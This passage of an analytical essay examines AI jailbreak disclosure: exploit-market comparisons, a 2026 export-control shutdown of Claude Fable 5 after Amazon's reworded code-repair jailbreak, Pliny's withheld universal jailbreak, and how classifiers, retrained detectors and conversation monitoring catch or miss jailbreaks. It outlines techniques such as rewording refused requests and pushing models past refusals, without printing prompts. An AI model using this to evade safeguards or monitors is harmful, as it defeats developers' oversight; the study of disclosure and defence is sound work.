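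Exploit brokers, who buy ways of breaking into devices and resell them, then offered higher prices. One of them, Zerodium, paid a team $1 million in 2015 for an iPhone jailbreak that worked through the web browser. MacRumors' *Zero-Day Acquisition Platform Triples iOS 10 Bug Bounty to $1.5 Million* (2016) reports that Zerodium's standard price then fell to $500,000 before tripling to $1.5 million. Zerodium's customers included government agencies and large corporations. It later offered $2 million for a jailbreak that needed no action from the phone's owner, according to Help Net Security's *Zerodium offers $2 million for remote iOS jailbreak*.

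Apple's own bounty, announced in 2016, paid at most $200,000. Almost a year later, Vice's *iPhone Bugs Are Too Valuable to Report to Apple* quoted researchers who said anyone interested only in money would sell elsewhere. Eight anonymous members of Apple's programme had not reported any bugs. Some needed unfixed bugs to get far enough into the phone to study it, a motive that a closed group would recognize.

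Apple could have afforded to pay more, but there are reasons not to match a broker's price. Katie Moussouris, who devised a $100,000 prize at Microsoft, told Fortune (2019) that very large bounties make it harder to hire people to prevent bugs, because those people could earn a whole salary by reporting a single bug.

### Did high prices end the free releases?

There is some evidence that jailbreakers kept valuable exploits private. In December 2016 Luca Todesco, then 19, jailbroke a reporter's new iPhone 7 in Italy. Todesco had shown the jailbreak on YouTube but had no plans to release the method, which Vice said might be worth up to $1 million. When Vice published its article in 2017, there was no public jailbreak for the current version of the iPhone's software.

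But at the same time, Apple also made the phone much harder to break into and hired some of the best jailbreakers. It copied their most popular features, so fewer users wanted a jailbreak, and it patched public jailbreaks faster. Jay Freeman, who created the main app store for jailbroken phones, recalled in *The Life, Death, and Legacy of iPhone Jailbreaking* that jailbreaks used to work for months.

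Free releases also continued after prices had risen. iDownloadBlog's *Why iPhone jailbreaks aren’t released as frequently as they once were* lists public jailbreaks for every version from iOS 11 to iOS 16, and attributes the later decline mainly to stronger security and Apple's hiring and bounties. Most of these releases would be hard to explain if brokers' million-dollar offers were the main cause of the decline.

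In 2020 Zerodium received so many iPhone exploits that it cut some prices and stopped buying certain types for two to three months. Its founder, Chaouki Bekrar, told SecurityWeek that public jailbreaks had probably contributed to the surplus by helping researchers find bugs faster. Prices for the rarest exploits didn't change. High prices probably kept some methods private, including Todesco's, but Apple's engineers seem to have done more than the brokers to end free releases.

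The comparison with AI is weaker still, mainly because the buyers want different things. A spy agency may pay $1 million for an iPhone exploit to get into someone else's phone, while a chatbot jailbreak only changes what the chatbot tells the person using it. The spy agency also needs the exploit itself. A scammer needs only the chatbot's answers, so AI sellers can charge for access without revealing the method.

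AI jailbreaks are also much easier to replace than iPhone jailbreaks. A modern iPhone jailbreak requires several rare bugs that work together, and Apple can permanently patch each one. A hobbyist may be able to reword a blocked AI prompt in an afternoon, so a seller can quickly replace a jailbreak that stops working, but so can every competitor. Free jailbreaks and open-weight models hold prices down further.

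A price of $30 for a set of instructions will tempt hardly anyone who posts jailbreaks for fun or credit to sell them instead. This could change for the best-defended models, where even professional testers struggle to find a universal jailbreak. If such a jailbreak also let criminals do something that no freely available model could do, its discoverer might get offers closer to the ones iPhone hackers got.

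## Does publicity bring repair or restrictions? The Fable 5 shutdown of 2026

Anyone who discovers a jailbreak, whether a hobbyist or a seller, has to guess whether publicity would lead to a fix or new restrictions. In June 2026, the US government acted on a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all its customers. This is the best evidence so far of what publicity leads to, although hardly anyone had seen the jailbreak that prompted the shutdown.

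### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Only a small number of trusted partners got Mythos 5, for defensive security work. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 June that Anthropic had repeatedly said models of this class were too good at hacking for general release. The public launch therefore depended on Fable 5's safeguards. When one of the model's classifiers blocks a request, the system passes it to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

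Within about a day, Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny described a method using several AI agents and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also released what was supposedly the model's system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before the user types anything.

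Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this wasn't a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5, and the rest contained only general information from public sources. Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, which works on nearly all language models, but the classifiers were still running. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the classifiers to obtain dangerous material.

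Outsiders can't settle this from screenshots. The fallback to Opus 4.8 might explain how another model's answers ended up in a conversation with Fable 5, in which case Pliny could have made an honest mistake. But Anthropic was also using a narrow definition of a jailbreak. Most people would say a model has been jailbroken if it refuses a question and then answers it under pressure, even if the answer is also in a library.

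Meanwhile, Amazon's researchers had found their own way to get Fable 5 to do security work it was supposed to refuse. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, promptly told the company. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Fortune that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) makes the escalation sound more deliberate, reporting that Amazon called officials that night to share its report. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

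Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat without giving details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from using them, including US residents and Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut everyone off. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m., after less than four days of availability.

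On 26 June the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

### Which disclosure led to the order

Hall, writing for the bounty programme 0DIN on 16 June, called Pliny's viral post the "proximate cause" of the shutdown because it drew enough attention for a regulator to notice. If Hall were right, this would be the clearest case yet of a published jailbreak causing everyone to lose access to the model.

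It is probably wrong. Hall gives no evidence for it, and the people directly involved give a different account. Anthropic traces the order to Amazon's report, and so, in effect, does David Sacks, the White House AI adviser. Fortune (2026) reported on 14 June that Sacks attributed the discovery to a highly credible partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government, which fits Amazon and can't mean Pliny. Anthropic and the White House agreed about very little that weekend, so their agreement on this point is strong evidence. The subject matter also fits Amazon better. Pliny's screenshots ranged from chemistry to manipulation, whereas the government's evidence, as Anthropic understood it, concerned a request to read some code and fix its flaws.

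0DIN also had a commercial reason to write about a famous jailbreak, since it sells a tool for testing models against its catalogue of less famous ones. Before the shutdown, 11 known jailbreaks from that catalogue worked on Fable 5, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Nobody in government seems to have reacted to those 11, so a working jailbreak isn't enough to get a model banned.

Pliny's post may have contributed a little. An official who had just read that a stranger had broken Fable 5 might have taken Jassy's remark more seriously. It isn't clear what the five other companies said. Officials were also concerned about Chinese access to Mythos, Axios reported. According to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5*, Semafor cited unnamed sources who said the government suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak.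 It was unclear what that suspicion was based on, but if it was correct, the government's rush is much easier to understand.

The evidence therefore doesn't support a simple link between publicity and bans. Pliny's public claim got a rebuttal in the trade press. The shutdown followed a report that the public never saw, which Amazon had shared with the developer and then with officials. Amazon had done most of what advocates of private reporting recommend, yet the outcome was worse for users than anything known to have followed a post on X. The shutdown seems to have happened because the news reached the White House from a source it trusted.

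### Moussouris's review of the Amazon report

Anthropic gave the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who devised Microsoft's early bug bounties. She also helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws and sits on an advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which issued the order. She described what the researchers had done in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, the company she runs.

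They started with open-source software that had publicly listed vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but fixed it when asked. In several further steps, done partly by hand, they turned the results into scripts for testing whether the repairs worked.

Moussouris said this was "not a guardrail bypass" and that defenders need to make such requests every day to find bugs, fix them and confirm that the fixes work. A model that can't help with this isn't much use to them. She also thought the behaviour couldn't be meaningfully fixed, because anything that stopped it would make the model worse at repairing software. The Decoder quotes her calling the order "an own goal against us".

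Her argument about defence is strong, but the claim that nothing was bypassed is harder to accept. Fable 5 refused a request and then did much the same work when the researchers reworded the request, which people would normally call a jailbreak. Her real objection is that Anthropic's safeguards shouldn't have blocked the first request. Anthropic came close to conceding this when it said that the technique had only entered its safety margin.

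The two sides also described the same scripts differently. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the concerns centred on Fable 5 writing "proofs of concept", code that demonstrates how someone could exploit a flaw. Moussouris called the scripts tests for patches. A script can be both, because often the surest way to test a patch is to see whether the attack still works. An attacker could use the same code against anyone who hasn't installed the patch. In this case the danger was small, since the flaws were either already public or planted by the researchers, and Anthropic found that much weaker models could produce the same demonstration.

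Readers have to take much of this on trust. Moussouris, whom Anthropic had chosen, believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, but by her account they hadn't read the report. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief who organized the letter, had at least spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, and he said the findings didn't appear unique to Anthropic's models.

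The administration cast Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", Axios reported. That doesn't answer anything she said about the code.

### The administration's view

The government's case was mainly about Anthropic's attitude. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that they issued the order reluctantly after he refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there had been a "lack of seriousness" about the release, and that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

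Acting before a full review was more reasonable than critics tended to admit. Anthropic had warned for months that Mythos-class models were dangerous. It then released one on the basis of its safeguards, and within three days a large technology company that had invested in Anthropic was telling the White House that those safeguards had failed. Few officials could judge the technical details overnight, and any who waited for a full review would have had to justify the delay if the model proved dangerous.

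But officials handled it poorly. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence and that the letter gave no specifics. It is hard to fix a flaw in 90 minutes without confirmation of which flaw it is, though Anthropic already had what it believed was the relevant report. Anthropic had also told the government several times about the planned release, and a source close to the company said the government hadn't objected. Later, according to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

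Politics may also have played a part. Anthropic had been fighting with the administration for months over how the military and others could use its models, and The Decoder, citing a source who spoke to Axios, reported that the White House wanted to send a message. An administration official gave a more technical reason for singling out Anthropic, which was that no other company's model reached the level of Mythos. Any model that did would have to go through the administration first, an arrangement that one person familiar with the matter called "a de-facto licensing regime". That description fits what the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote when the controls ended, which was that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

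Other companies will have noticed the shutdown. Stamos thought the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". Moussouris had seen something similar in 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added rules on "intrusion software" so broad that they accidentally covered people reporting flaws. She then spent years on the US expert group that negotiated exemptions for defensive work.

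### A repair that was also a restriction

Amazon's report did lead Anthropic to fix the jailbreak with a new classifier. CyberScoop describes the new safeguards as part of the agreement under which the Commerce Department let Fable 5 return. Anthropic had called the finding minor and might otherwise have fixed it later or not at all. So government pressure worked, if the aim was to get this jailbreak fixed.

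However, the fix was also a restriction, because the classifier catches more harmless coding requests, roughly as Moussouris had predicted. People who worry that disclosure makes models less useful can point to the harmless requests that now go to Opus 4.8 because of what Amazon found.

In July Anthropic released another model, Claude Opus 5, with looser limits. It lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code but still blocks searches of compiled programs, where the user is more likely to be an attacker. Anthropic said that its classifiers would intervene 85% less often than Fable 5's. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, suspected that Anthropic had improved the classifiers considerably but couldn't apply the improvements to Fable 5 because of "issues with the White House". This is a guess, and Opus 5 is also less capable of carrying out attacks, which is a good reason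 for looser limits. But within about six weeks of the shutdown Anthropic was openly offering much the same help that Amazon's researchers had needed a workaround to get, which suggests it never thought the help was very dangerous.

The dispute also improved the options for people who report jailbreaks. Anthropic's new HackerOne programme for Fable 5 lets anyone report a hacking jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, while its programme for chemical and biological weapons still requires one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference, since the weapons jailbreaks are hardly less serious than the hacking ones. As an example of what can happen without pressure, they describe an email Barton-Cooper sent to Elon Musk's AI company in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak. It included redacted evidence that the company's model had given clear instructions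 for a massively destructive chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

The response to a jailbreak depends heavily on who hears about it, and sometimes hardly at all on how serious it is. Developers don't always ignore private reports, but an email about a chemical weapon was ignored, while some test scripts led to a national emergency.

In its agreement with the government, Anthropic also promised to notify the appropriate officials when someone identifies a significant jailbreak, and to share the new safeguards so that the government can test them. If a finding reported to Anthropic in confidence is serious enough, officials will therefore learn of it too. Most security professionals would probably welcome that, but someone whose main fear is another shutdown might not report at all.

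### The jailbreak Pliny withheld

On 24 July 2026, a little over three weeks after Fable 5 came back, Pliny announced a universal jailbreak that supposedly worked on all major models. Pliny invited experts to ask for it but didn't publish it, citing fear of "more model bans". Pliny also said that publishing it wouldn't make the world more dangerous.

This was a surprising decision for someone who had posted a complete GPT-4o jailbreak within hours of that model's launch, and whose group, BT6, turns down work if it can't release the data. Pliny was worried about what the government would do to the models, and explicitly rejected the usual reason for withholding a powerful jailbreak, that criminals might use it, even though most people would have approved of that reason.

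The reasoning resembles that of a closed group, but Pliny expected to lose access to the model as well as a jailbreak. After a fix, a jailbreaker can reword the prompt and try again, which is impossible once the developer has switched off the model.

The fear seems realistic. The government had shut down a model over a narrow jailbreak that produced nothing new, so it might well have reacted badly to a universal one that anybody could paste into Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini. Anthropic had a similar worry, and said in June that new releases would essentially stop if the government applied the same standard to every company.

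However, some evidence already suggested that a universal jailbreak needn't lead to a ban. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy, reported in its issue for the week of 11 July that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had gone public after Washington lifted restrictions on access, and that the UK AI Security Institute had found universal hacking jailbreaks for it within hours. The newsletter called this the same pattern that had forced Fable 5 offline. If anything, the GPT-5.6 Sol jailbreaks were worse, since Amazon's jailbreak was narrow. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have stayed available, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still calling it OpenAI's flagship on 3 August.

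Two differences between the cases might explain this. The institute is a government body that works with developers and doesn't post its prompts on X. OpenAI was also on better terms with the administration, which had already reviewed who could use the model. Pliny had neither advantage and could reasonably have expected less patience. Still, the comparison suggests that the government wasn't going to ban every model with a universal jailbreak, so Pliny's fear seems somewhat exaggerated.

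### Why a committed publisher might hold back

Pliny's statement that publication was safe counts against the explanation that Pliny had come to think some jailbreaks were better kept private. Someone who had become worried about misuse would be unlikely to say that. Pliny also kept publishing other material. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the start of September, Pliny posted its system prompt within hours, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Fable 5.1遭黑客破解，27万字提示词泄露* (2026). The prompt was more than 275,000 characters long, and Pliny mocked Anthropic's published version as about 10% of the whole.

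A system prompt mostly shows readers how a company instructs its product, though the headline called this one a crack. It included a rule against drawing Sonic the Hedgehog. The prompt is embarrassing for Anthropic and no help to someone building a weapon, so a person could publish it while trying not to provoke a ban. Pliny seems to have changed tactics but kept the goal of giving people freer access to AI. Publishing had always served that goal, but in July Pliny apparently decided that this particular post would reduce people's access.

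Pliny may also have wanted influence. Saying nothing would have been safer if the only aim had been to avoid a ban. The government acted in June on a report that the public couldn't read, so announcing that every major model has a universal jailbreak could alarm officials even without the prompt. But the announcement let Pliny criticize model bans, claim credit for an impressive discovery and decide which experts deserved to see it. Deciding who sees it is an awkward role for Pliny, who has spent years objecting to companies that decide what other people may know.

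These motives can coexist, since many people who sincerely oppose a policy also enjoy being consulted about it. The invitation to experts may also have been a practical compromise, because there was no good place to report a jailbreak that affected everyone. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that Google, Meta and Musk's company exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, and OpenAI's biology bounty requires the kind of secrecy agreement that Pliny dislikes. Anthropic's new programme would have been a better fit, but it covers only hacking, and under Anthropic's promise the report might have gone straight to the officials Pliny was trying not to provoke.

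The jailbreak may not have worked as well as Pliny said. A claim to have broken every major model attracts attention whether or not it is true, and fear of bans is a convenient reason not to show the prompt. Pliny had published many working jailbreaks, which is a good reason to believe this claim. But six weeks earlier, Anthropic had disputed that the screenshots for Pliny's previous big claim showed what Pliny said they did.

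The claim that a single prompt worked on "all major models" could be true. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. But the result also leaves some doubt, because it covers only two of the four. As of 30 June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, despite thousands of hours of testing before its launch. A prompt that worked on Fable 5 and all its competitors would have been a much greater achievement than a jailbreak of the weakest of them. "All major models" is also vague enough to leave out a model on which the prompt failed.

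An expert who received the prompt could clear up most of this by naming the models it worked on and the date of the test, without revealing the wording. By early December nobody seems to have done so. No developer appears to have confirmed the jailbreak publicly, and Pliny doesn't seem to have published it. Perhaps the recipients promised to keep quiet, or few people asked for the prompt. Developers could have asked too, and may have received the prompt and fixed the flaw without telling anyone. If they didn't, and Pliny's claim was true, every major developer has spent more than four months with a serious flaw that its discoverer was offering to show to experts.

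## Does publishing a jailbreak stop it from working?

Closed groups hide jailbreaks because they expect publicity to bring a fix, and many publishers post them for the same reason. Pliny disagrees, claiming that nobody has ever fully patched a Pliny jailbreak. Real cases support both views, partly because people use "fix" to mean blocking one prompt, blocking every version of a technique, or removing the weakness that makes the technique work. Developers can block a prompt easily and a technique with a lot of effort, but nobody has yet removed the weakness.

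### What developers can fix

The simplest fix is to block the exact text of a prompt, such as the several paragraphs of "Do Anything Now". This hardly affects other users, who are very unlikely to type the same text, but it fails once someone changes enough of the words. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested leading models for the research group FAR.AI. They expected companies to have patched the exact prompts that circulate widely, so they mostly kept the ideas behind public jailbreaks and changed the wording.

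To block a technique, a developer has to catch wordings that nobody has written yet, which usually means retraining a classifier. Anthropic's staff revise the written rules that its classifiers follow, prepare new training examples from them, retrain the classifiers, and check that they still block what they should. The classifiers are much smaller than the model they protect, so the company can update them without changing the model.

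Removing the weakness would require a model that recognizes a harmful request however it is phrased. Safety training aims for this, but retraining a leading model is slow and expensive. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) say in *JailbreaksOverTime* that the safety training of models in use is therefore often months behind the latest jailbreaks. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant.

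Another approach is to keep dangerous information out of the model. In *Dark LLMs*, Fire, Elbazis and colleagues (2025) recommend filtering it out of the training data, and hope that developers will learn to remove it from finished models. No jailbreak would be able to extract information the model doesn't contain. But the approach is less suited to subjects like software security, because a model needs a lot of information about how software fails to repair insecure software.

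Developers can also monitor conversations afterwards. This doesn't stop a jailbreak from working the first time, but they can ban the account and use the conversation to train the next classifier.

### What a fix costs

Anthropic's response to the Amazon report is the best-documented case of blocking a technique. The company retrained its classifier within 18 days, and the classifier now blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

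That is fast compared with ordinary software fixes. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's role in finding software flaws, examined 1,417 notices from a programme that gives companies 120 days to fix a reported flaw. The median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days each year from 2016 to 2026. But Anthropic had its newest model offline and the government waiting, and few other jailbreaks will get the same attention. A software patch also usually removes the flaw, whereas the 99% figure applies only to the specific technique Amazon reported. Anthropic gives no figure for new variations on it, or for how many more harmless coding requests the classifier now flags.

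Anthropic's biology classifier shows more clearly how blocking harmless questions affects users. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. People who asked about their own lab results could be switched to a weaker model. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules to allow more harmless questions, consulted experts and retrained the classifier, which cut these switches by about 85%. Fable 5 still hands off questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

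It was therefore quicker to block too much than to work out what to allow. If developers respond to published jailbreaks in the same way, users will notice extra refusals some weeks before they notice improvements. People in closed groups complain that exposure makes models worse, which may be true for the first month but not over the first year.

Given more time, a developer can block more attacks while refusing fewer harmless requests. Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers examined the user's question and the model's answer separately, and testers found two kinds of attack that exploited this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a redesigned system that reads the answer together with the question. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old design and two in 226,000 on the new one. That is about half the rate,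 though two is a small number to rely on.

The redesigned classifier needed about 50% more compute, so Anthropic added a lighter check for all conversations and used the redesigned classifier only for suspicious ones. Experts working outside the bounty programme still found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. The final version used less than a fortieth of the compute of the first redesign and flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the original system. On a service with a million requests a day, it would block 500 requests instead of 3,800. But the work took most of a year, and a company is unlikely to do that much in response to one post on X.

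### Detectors that keep learning

Piet and colleagues tested how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. They assembled about 3,900 jailbreak attempts and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month's data. The detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, because people had moved on to jailbreaks that looked different.

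The researchers then retrained the detector every week. Paying people to label each new prompt would have been very expensive, so they trained the detector on its own labels. Over the whole period, the retrained detector missed only 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with about 4% for the one they didn't retrain. Both were set to flag one harmless prompt in a thousand. Labels from people worked no better, because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for each week's detector to recognize most of the next week's.

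The test favoured the detector, so this result may not hold for every jailbreak. The researchers simulated about 3,000 of the jailbreak attempts by drawing ten prompts a day from a set of 76 and attaching a different harmful question to each. The prompts came from archived copies of Jailbreak Chat, Alex Albert's website, and the researchers drew popular or rising ones more often. The detector must often have received a prompt that it had already received the week before. That is a reasonable imitation of what happens to a popular public jailbreak, but we can learn little from it about one that 20 people share on a private server. The researchers also assumed that attackers weren't trying to get past the detector, and they measured what a developer could do rather than what OpenAI actually did in 2023.

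The retrained detector missed unfamiliar attacks much more often. On two automated kinds of jailbreak that weren't in the researchers' data, it caught only 10% and 14% of the attempts that produced harmful answers. A form of monitoring caught 51% and 79%. It takes a conversation in which the model gave a harmful answer, separates the jailbreak from the question, and tries the same jailbreak on ten other forbidden questions. If the jailbreak produces several different kinds of harm, it is probably universal. Because this method tests whether a jailbreak works, whether or not its wording is familiar, an original idea gives a closed group less protection.

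### Old jailbreaks on new models

A published jailbreak may also stop working on the next model. Of the jailbreaks in 0DIN's catalogue, 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Hall calls 11 a minimum because the shutdown cut the test short, but the decline is probably real. If 0DIN had finished only a third of its testing, the full figure might have been around 33, still far below 91. The company also sells testing against this catalogue, so it has little reason to understate how many old jailbreaks still work.

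But the counts don't show that publicity caused the fall. On 0DIN's disclosure page, hidden reports outnumber public ones by about eight to one, so most of the jailbreaks in the catalogue were probably never public. Anthropic may have learned from the public ones, seen some of the hidden ones, or built better defences overall. 0DIN could help settle this by publishing separate counts for public and hidden jailbreaks.

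Other tests also show old methods becoming less effective. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 published methods on 12 Llama and GPT models, with 60 forbidden questions for each method. Newer models generally resisted better than older ones, especially within the same family. The researchers counted a success only when the model fully answered the original question, and by that standard some methods did much worse than their inventors had reported. Some jailbreaks that people think a developer has fixed may therefore never have worked very well.

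A jailbreak can become less reliable even when nobody has tried to fix it. For *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small models. They did three training runs on each of 25 collections of text, then safety-trained two copies of each resulting model on the same examples in different orders. They called a prompt reliable if it worked at least nine times in ten. A prompt that was reliable on one model was also reliable 75% of the time on the other model from the same run, 61% of the time on a model from a different run on the same text, and 59% of the time on a model trained on different text.

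So when a company trains a new model from scratch, some jailbreaks will become less reliable by chance, and both camps may credit or blame publicity. Those jailbreaks can still be useful, though. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model succeeded only about 7% less often on a model from a new training run. These models were tiny by commercial standards and had no separate classifiers, so the percentages may not apply to Claude or ChatGPT.

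Chance also makes it hard for an individual to tell whether a jailbreak still works. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) ran each prompt ten times.

Nearly one prompt in five received both the lowest and the highest possible score across those ten runs, according to that paper. Someone who tries a jailbreak once and gets a refusal may announce that the developer has patched it, when a second attempt would have worked. A prompt that now works only half the time still has about a 97% chance of working at least once in five attempts.

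### Public techniques that still work

Many techniques have kept working long after they were published. Fire and colleagues started with a method posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier and found that it still worked on many leading models. They developed a stronger version and reported it to several companies. Some didn't reply, and others said it fell outside their bounty programmes. The researchers don't say which models failed or how many they tested, so their result doesn't show how often public methods last that long. One very effective prompt in the 2023 study *Do Anything Now* had been online for over 240 days.

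The Inception jailbreak may have lasted even longer. iGuRu.gr reports that the researcher who says it still works on Anthropic's models described several such methods in July with collaborators from CERT. CERT's involvement makes it more likely that this Inception is the one in CERT's 2025 notice.

Telling the company doesn't guarantee a fix either. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how its researchers reported their findings to Anthropic and OpenAI that spring. OpenAI thanked them and passed the findings on, while Anthropic gave no meaningful feedback. The researchers considered such jailbreaks "inherently complex to fix". When companies do act, the fix is probably more often partial. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports that an attack first tested in May was much weaker on GPT-5.6 Sol after disclosure and model updates,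 but still sometimes worked.

The FAR.AI tests are the strongest evidence that publishing a jailbreak isn't enough to stop it from working. In July 2026 Timm and colleagues combined 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, into 1,000 random jailbreaks and 500 that an experienced tester put together. They asked about weapons and hacking, and called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the questions in one subject. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the random jailbreaks and 385 of the tester's were universal. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random ones and 231 of the tester's were. They found none on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

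All four companies could have read about most of these techniques, so the differences in their defences must come mainly from how they responded. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest defences to more than a year of work on several layers of safeguards. A new model isn't necessarily harder to jailbreak. Grok 4.5 eliminated the universal jailbreaks for biology that the tester had found in Grok 4.3, but it had as many or more in the other subjects.

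Timm and colleagues didn't test methods that adjust an attack according to the model's replies. This may be why they found nothing on GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the UK AI Security Institute had broken it within hours. They also found no universal jailbreaks on Opus 4.8, where 91 of 0DIN's jailbreaks had worked. 0DIN counted anything in its catalogue that worked, while Timm and colleagues looked only for broad failures on the most dangerous subjects, where companies have put most of their effort. A jailbreak for explicit fiction may therefore last longer than one for nerve agents, regardless of who knows about it.

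Open-weight models are a separate case, because a developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports a test of 73 prompts, many from Reddit, Discord and other public sources, on six small models. Of these prompts, 49 worked on one of Google's Gemma models, but only eight worked on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The developer's choices before release clearly matter a lot, but publishing a jailbreak after release can help the developer improve only the next version.

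### When it makes sense to keep quiet

OpenAI's November 2023 update of GPT-3.5 weakened widely shared and obscure jailbreaks almost equally, so obscurity helped only slightly, if at all. This is the nearest thing to the best test of whether secrecy keeps jailbreaks working, which would be to take a few hundred new ones, publish a random half and try all of them every week. Nobody seems to have run that test, and publishing the dangerous jailbreaks would be hard to justify.

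Secrecy should help most when a group has a new technique and the developer is quick to retrain its classifiers. Publishing the technique would give the developer the idea and plenty of examples, while a few careful users might leave too little evidence to train on. The group's advantage would last until the developer noticed the pattern or replaced the model, which might not be long, since new models now arrive every few months.

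Secrecy makes much less difference when a jailbreak only rewords a familiar technique, because a classifier trained on that technique will probably block it anyway. If the developer has no such classifier, the group can reword the prompt after each fix, as Pliny reports doing, so after publishing it would need only an afternoon to get the jailbreak working again. Groups that use Grok or an open-weight model have even less to protect. Most role-players are probably in one of these positions, which may be why so many share their presets openly.

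Publishers are right that exposure can force a fix, but mainly at companies that already have the staff and classifiers to make one. Those companies could usually make the same fix from a private report. Public pressure is more useful against a company that ignores private reports, although the FAR.AI results suggest that years of public jailbreaks haven't been enough to make every company build strong defences.

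If companies can't block a technique, publishing it won't stop it from working, so a closed group loses its main reason for hiding it. The group might still fear that a company will instead block the whole subject, as Anthropic did with biology at launch, or ban the people who use the technique. Pliny's fear of model bans is an extreme version of this worry, and it makes sense even for someone who thinks every patch will fail.

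Publishing an unfixable technique is more dangerous for everyone else, because criminals get a tool that keeps working and the public gets no fix. Programmers who build products on these models still need a warning, but a discoverer can tell them which models the technique works on and how often it works without posting the prompt.

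## Do developers find unreported jailbreaks by other means?

A closed group can keep its jailbreak off X and Reddit, but its members usually have to type it into a service the developer runs. The developer might notice it there, read about it on a forum, or find the same trick in its own tests. These methods seem to work well for popular jailbreaks and familiar techniques, but much less well for a prompt that only a few people use.

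### How developers spot suspicious conversations

Developers can't read every conversation, so they use automated systems to flag those that might matter. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes one in which a fast classifier checks whether a message concerns cybersecurity or biology and chemistry. If it does, a slower model identifies the kind of threat the answer poses and blocks the most dangerous answers. An account that is flagged often enough gets a closer automated review and sometimes a human one, after which OpenAI may restrict or ban it.

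In OpenAI's tests on difficult examples, the system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases that it should have caught. It would probably do better on cruder misuse. But some of the examples came from OpenAI's own investigators and others were synthetic, and OpenAI can't test a monitor on a kind of jailbreak that nobody at the company has thought of.

This system covers only those two areas. For other subjects, OpenAI at least estimates how often its models break the rules. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it had the model rewrite the last answer in a sample of old ChatGPT conversations and used software to label the results. It forecast that about 0.07% of answers would contain disallowed sexual content. It didn't estimate how many of those would involve a jailbreak, and some users presumably get such answers without much effort.

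False alarms make the search harder. Suppose 100 of a million conversations contain a successful jailbreak, and a later review flags 80 of them along with 0.05% of the harmless ones. Reviewers would then have about 580 conversations to read, and about one in seven would contain a jailbreak. These numbers are invented, but real jailbreaks are probably rare enough to cause the same problem.
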